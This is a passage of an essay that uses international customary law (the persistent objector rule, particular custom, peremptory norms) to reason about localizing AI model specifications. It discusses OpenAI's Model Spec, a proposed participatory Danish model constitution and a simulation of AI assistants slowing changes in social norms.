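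The Fisheries case is the usual authority. Britain also relied on a rule that a state could not close off a bay more than ten miles wide. The Court found no such general rule, then added that the rule would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast. The Court didn't need this second point, since it had already rejected the general rule.

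The other early authority has the same weakness. In the Asylum case of 1950, the Court said that even if the custom Colombia relied on had existed, it could not have been used against Peru, because Peru had rejected it by not ratifying the relevant treaties. Governments' statements now provide better evidence for the rule. When the Commission included it in the conclusions, almost all the delegations that discussed it in the General Assembly's legal committee approved, as Chimni acknowledges in a note.

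The 2018 conclusions left open whether the exemption covers peremptory norms, but in 2022 the Commission stated that a persistent objector is not exempt from them. South Africa defended apartheid for decades against almost every other government. Its objections were clear and persistent, but they did not entitle it to practise apartheid.

### Whom the rule serves

Chimni calls the persistent objector rule an "escape route" for powerful states. He argues that Western lawyers developed it after the Cold War began, as the number of states was growing and the old powers could expect to lose votes. The term became standard only after Ian Brownlie's 1966 textbook, whose first edition cited no authority for the rule. Kelly, in a passage Chimni quotes, points out that Latin American governments had earlier objected continuously to the rules on how states must treat foreigners and their property,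 but lawyers considered them bound anyway. In Kelly's words, custom seems "consensual for some and universal for others".

Former colonies also complain that they could not object to rules that formed before they were independent, and had to accept those rules as they stood when they joined the international community. The usual justification is that a new state implicitly consents to existing custom when it takes part in the system and relies on some of its rules. This consent is weak, because a new state can hardly exchange ambassadors or sign treaties without taking part. The American law professor Andrew Guzman has proposed letting a new state object at its creation and treating it as a persistent objector from then on. Chimni replies that the proposal comes too late, because most of the states it would have helped are already decades old.

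The rule also favours governments with large legal staffs. A state must notice that a rule is forming before it can object, and many poorer states don't follow such claims closely. They vote at the United Nations, but often without the explanation that would make a vote a clear objection.

Defenders of the rule, such as Brownlie, argue that custom ultimately depends on the consent of states, so a majority should not be able to bind a state that has refused all along. The rule can protect weak states as well as strong ones, as when Norway, a small country, faced the world's leading fishing and naval powers in 1951. Powerful states also give up their objections. Britain and the United States defended the three-mile limit for decades, but both claimed twelve miles by the end of the 1980s.

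Kelly shares Chimni's doubts about the rule's fairness and validity but still wants international law to depend on the general acceptance of states. He argues that governments have some democratic legitimacy because voters elect many of them, and the others at least come from the societies they govern. By contrast, the members of campaigning organisations are generally neither elected nor broadly representative, and international judges are a small legal elite.

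The argument from consent is sound, but it supports a wider exemption than the law allows. If a state can refuse a rule because law needs its consent, a state that did not exist when the rule formed should be able to refuse it too. Guzman's proposal is more consistent than the present rule.

AI developers can still adopt something like it. When a company adds support for Wolof, for example, its existing defaults reach people who had no chance to comment on them during drafting. The company could invite Wolof speakers to challenge those defaults before the launch, and treat their objections as seriously as earlier ones.

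### What an objection to an AI norm could be

A state whose objection to a rule meets the conditions is exempt from that rule. It doesn't need anyone's permission, and other states don't have to accept its reasons. Hardly any objection to an AI norm exempts the objector in this way.

| Objection | Who can make it | What it changes | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the model | A user, where the specification allows it | That user's conversations | The model |
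| A poor rating or a feedback form | A user | Possibly later training | Nobody |
| A public complaint | Anyone, including people the model describes | Nothing directly | Nobody |
| A diplomatic protest | A government | Nothing directly | Nobody, though the company may reply |
| A law or court order | A legislature or court | The model's behaviour where the law applies | The company |

An instruction comes closest to the persistent objector rule, because it takes effect at once and exempts only the person who gives it. But it doesn't help someone who objects to what the model tells other people. A law can, but only where a government is willing to act for them. Chimni complains that international law gives no weight to objections from social movements, and the table has a similar gap.

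OpenAI wants its models to follow their specification and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, even where some people would disagree with the result. It argues that training models to decide which instructions to obey, based on its own view of what is good for society, would make the company a judge of morality at a very broad level. That is a fair reason to keep the model from weighing every complaint it reads, but it means that outside objections have to go to the people who write the specification.

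Timing is another obstacle. If a company publishes a clause only when it adopts it, every outside objection arrives after the norm has formed, which is too late under the Commission's test.

To fix this without giving each objector a veto, a developer could publish draft clauses and keep a public list of objections. Each entry would need the clause, the date, the objector's reasons, the people the objector claims to speak for, and the developer's answer. An objection should stay on the list through later versions until the objector withdraws it or the developer changes the clause. Requiring people to repeat their objections for each release would favour organisations with paid staff, just as requiring states to object persistently favours those with large foreign ministries.

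### Custom among a few states

A persistent objector is not bound by a general rule. Some states may also share a rule of their own, which lawyers call particular custom. Under the Commission's conclusions, such a rule may be "regional, local or other", so the states that share it need not be neighbours. A lawyer must still prove practice and acceptance among the states concerned. Under the commentaries, this test is stricter than the one for general custom, because every state the rule is supposed to bind must have accepted it.

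Colombia failed this test in the Asylum case. Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, the leader of a Peruvian opposition party, took refuge in Colombia's embassy in Lima in January 1949, after Peru's government accused him of leading a military rebellion. Colombia claimed that a custom particular to Latin America gave it the right to classify his offence on its own. The Court required Colombia to prove that the custom had become binding on Peru. Peru's location in the region was not enough to bind it, and neither was its neighbours' acceptance of the custom.

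Portugal did better in the Right of Passage case of 1960, which concerned its enclaves of Dadra and Nagar Haveli. The Court found that Portuguese civilians, officials and goods had a right to cross the Indian territory in between, but that soldiers and armed police did not. Britain and then India had let the first group cross for more than a century, under constant and uniform practice. The Court rejected India's argument that two states were too few to make a local custom. But it found that India had not broken its obligations when it stopped passage in 1954, because the right was subject to Indian regulation and there was unrest in the area.

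These cases support using local norms in an AI specification, but not assuming that everyone in a place shares them. A practice can be binding between very few parties if they have all accepted it. It doesn't bind a party that has refused it, even if all of that party's neighbors have agreed to it.

### The limit on localization

OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025 gives each instruction one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Context can override a guideline without anyone saying so. For example, a user's request to talk like a pirate can override the guideline against swearing. Localization, which means adapting a model to a country, language or community, may not override anything above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Mowshowitz found the October 2026 version similar in philosophy and practice,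 though this clause may have changed.

The limit applies to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, including ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages other companies that build on its models to follow the same principle but doesn't require it. A bank in Jordan could therefore adapt its own assistant further than OpenAI would adapt ChatGPT there, as long as the bank follows OpenAI's other rules.

Local usage can therefore change the tone of ChatGPT's answers but not, for instance, its default of taking no side on moral questions, which only an explicit instruction can override. This protects a user in a conservative town from a model that assumes she shares her neighbours' opinions. But it is still unclear whose "level of acceptance" the objectivity rule refers to. ChatGPT could measure acceptance among Danes for Danish users and among Egyptians for Egyptian users, arguably without overriding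 any default.

The exception for legal compliance gives governments more influence than communities have. Suppose most people in a country dislike public criticism of the army. Their dislike can't override a principle above the guideline level, but a law against such criticism might. Some exception is unavoidable, because a company has to obey the laws of the countries it operates in. OpenAI promises more transparency when it significantly adapts behaviour to local laws, especially where fundamental human rights could be at stake. Users can then at least learn that the restriction comes from a government and not from general opinion.

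The Model Spec's red lines apply to every deployment and include bans on using the models for persecution or mass surveillance. Read with the localization clause, they should prevail over a law that required the model to help identify members of a banned religion. They work roughly like peremptory norms in international law, which limit both local custom and persistent objectors. But no outside body decides whether OpenAI has kept to its red lines.

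### A constitution for a Danish model

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose going further than localization. Using Denmark as their example, they want countries that build their own open models to write constitutions for those models, with citizens taking part. They argue that without a constitution, a national model would at best end up with the values of the large AI companies.

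For Denmark, they start from values, norms and law. The values come from a 2016 survey of 300,000 Danes, in which the welfare society, freedom, trust, equality before the law and gender equality ranked highest. For norms, they suggest international AI principles and the ethics of professions such as medicine, journalism and social work. Law sets the minimum and includes European Union law as well as the Danish constitution and the rules on public administration. They reject a "Denmark first" approach because Danish values are largely Nordic and much Danish law is European.

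A model that fits local practice better could help people with everyday problems. If a woman in Aarhus loses her housing benefit, a model with these sources should tell her that the authority owes her reasons and that she may be able to complain to the parliamentary ombudsman. A model that follows mostly American practice might tell her to find a lawyer.

The survey is weaker evidence because it was an open online vote, organised by Denmark's culture minister, and shows the preferences of people who chose to take part. The ten winning values also included the country's Christian heritage, which a Danish Muslim may reasonably not consider one of her own values.

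Beltoft and colleagues propose that a committee address such disagreements by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A settled provision has no serious objections left. An underdetermined one deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance where the laws of two countries conflict. For a contested provision, the constitution would include a main text and one or more minority texts, with a note of who proposed each and why. The same committee would draft all of them, because a separate group might write the minority's version badly. Later committees would review the disagreement and could make a minority text the main one.

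This is more generous than the persistent objector rule, which gives an objecting state an exemption. A Danish minority would get its position into the document, with the same standing as the majority's. If one group's texts stayed in the minority in version after version, outsiders could also see the pattern and ask whether somebody had captured the process.

An issue counts as contested only if the disagreement about it survives informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and is shared by a constituency rather than held only by individuals. The circumcision of boys would probably qualify in Denmark, where polls have found large majorities in favour of a ban, while Jewish and Muslim organisations defend the practice. The model could then describe both positions, or use the main text by default and the minority text in settings where it fits.

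Because the procedure requires a constituency, it protects minorities from the majority better than it protects people who disagree with their own minority. For example, a Muslim father in Odense who doesn't want to circumcise his son but also opposes a ban may find that neither text expresses his view, and he has no organisation to propose a third.

### Who speaks for the community

Beltoft and colleagues tested whether hostile citizens could take over their process. They simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, with half the seats for the model's developers and half for citizens chosen by lot. Citizens proposed 20 provisions in each of 100 rounds, and the committee voted on them. Hostile citizens tried to push harmful provisions through, but until they made up more than 55% of the population, no more than a tenth of the adopted provisions were harmful in at least 95% of runs.

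This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the simulation assumes that every developer is honest. An honest member votes for a harmful provision by mistake 15% of the time, and a hostile member votes for it 95% of the time. If *b* is the hostile share of the committee, a harmful provision gets half the votes on average when 0.95*b* + 0.15(1 − *b*) = 0.5, which happens when *b* is about 44%. With half the seats reserved for honest developers, hostile citizens would have to make up about 88% of the population to reach that share on average, compared with 44% without reserved seats. An unlucky draw of members can make a run fail at a much lower hostile share.

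Beltoft and colleagues' own comparison supports this. When at least three quarters of citizens were hostile, nearly everything the committee adopted was harmful if developers held at most a quarter of the seats, and harmless if they held three quarters. The researchers acknowledge that the safer arrangement leaves citizens with less power. It is also safe only if the developers are trustworthy, and in a national project they may work for the government.

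The simulation can't show whether a sincere majority would treat a minority's claim fairly, because it labels each provision as harmful or harmless in advance and has no separate constituencies. Even with no hostile citizens, the committee granted only 82% of the genuine claims of disagreement and finished with an average of 465 items waiting, so a minority could lose because the committee never reached its claim.

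Denmark is also an easy case. Its courts are independent, and European law limits what its parliament can put into the legal layer. A government that jails its critics could fill the same three layers with loyalty surveys, official codes of ethics and its own criminal law. Beltoft and colleagues treat commitments based on human rights as settled from the start, which would prevent this if the drafters respected those commitments, but such a government would choose the drafters.

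Local norms are still worth using, because the alternative is often a foreign default that nobody in the country chose. But the Asylum case suggests that while a model can rely on local usage to decide what to assume about users who have said nothing, it shouldn't hold them to that usage once they say they don't share it. In Kuwait, for example, a model could assume that a business lunch during Ramadan is a bad idea. If a user says he doesn't fast, the model should help him plan his meals and mention that eating in public during fasting hours is illegal there, since he needs to know the law. It shouldn't lecture him about fasting just because his neighbours are devout.

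### When the norm changes after training

Custom can change when a state departs from a rule and others come to accept the departure. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that Iceland could not impose its 50-mile fishing limit on Britain and West Germany. Iceland was already preparing to claim 200 miles, and did so in 1975. British warships protected trawlers inside the new zone, but by January 1977 Britain had declared a 200-mile fishing limit of its own. A 1982 treaty gave every coastal state the right to such a zone.

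Iceland's claim would have failed if all its advisers had treated the old limit as fixed. A trained model may be that kind of adviser, because the norms it learned change little unless the developer retrains or replaces it, or its instructions or a web search correct them. In April 2020, a job applicant using a model trained only on pre-2020 text would have got the advice to offer a firm handshake. So would everyone else who asked, whereas a human adviser who had missed the news would have misled only a few people.

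Revising the specification doesn't automatically correct models already in use. According to its release notes, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024, from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available to developers for the time being. By then OpenAI had revised the Model Spec several times.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models what could happen if everyone had a personal assistant while norms were changing. Each simulated person learns from their surroundings and neighbours, and their assistant keeps a running estimate of their values. Because the estimate is based on the past, the assistant pulls the person back towards what they used to think.

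In the simplest version, with one person and norms that shift at a constant speed *v*, the person's values lag behind the norms by

(*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*),

where *w* is how fast the person learns from the surroundings, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls, and *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. With the paper's default values, *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, so the lag is twice what it would be without an assistant. If the pull is five times as strong, the lag is six times as long.

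A sudden change in norms is harder to recover from. In one simulation, people whose assistants had little influence on them adapted quickly after a large shock, while people whose assistants had a strong influence stayed far from the new norm. The second group kept using their assistants because the assistants still agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

These assistants learn from their users, but a norm fixed in training may not update at all, which corresponds to a *λ* of zero. The same equations then imply that a person never fully adapts to a one-time change and settles between the old norm and the new one. With the default *α* of 0.1 and *w* of 0.05, the person would move only a third of the way.

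Change slows further when Tomašev and colleagues also let institutions respond to what people think. If institutions adjust as fast as people learn, then by the paper's formula norms would move at half the speed of the outside pressure for change without assistants, and at a third of that speed with the default assistants. In another extension, values set by the developer pulled separate communities towards each other even when they had little contact. This is directly relevant to a specification that tells one model to follow "accepted" norms everywhere.

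The slowdown is plausible, but its size is unknown. All these numbers come from assumptions, not from observing users. There is some evidence that models influence people. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, with effects that lasted at least two months. But we can't infer from this what *α* would be for views about marriage or manners. The model also leaves out younger generations replacing older ones, which is one of the main ways norms change.

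The most debatable assumption Tomašev and colleagues make is that people do best when they match their surroundings. By that measure, any pull towards older values is harmful. They concede that norms can also get worse, for example when a society erodes its human rights protections, and that an assistant that held to older values might then help. A model would be right to keep treating torture as wrong after a government had persuaded most citizens otherwise, even though it would be lagging in Tomašev and colleagues' sense.

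International law makes some rules harder to change than others. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, only a later norm of the same standing can modify a peremptory norm, so a few states can't weaken one by breaking it. Ordinary custom has no such protection. A drafter can make the same distinction by dating the evidence for every appeal to usage and setting a date for its next review, while exempting clauses that rest on peremptory norms from expiry. At the review, the developer should look at users' corrections. If many people in one country keep telling the model that its advice on greetings is out of date, the norm has probably changed there.
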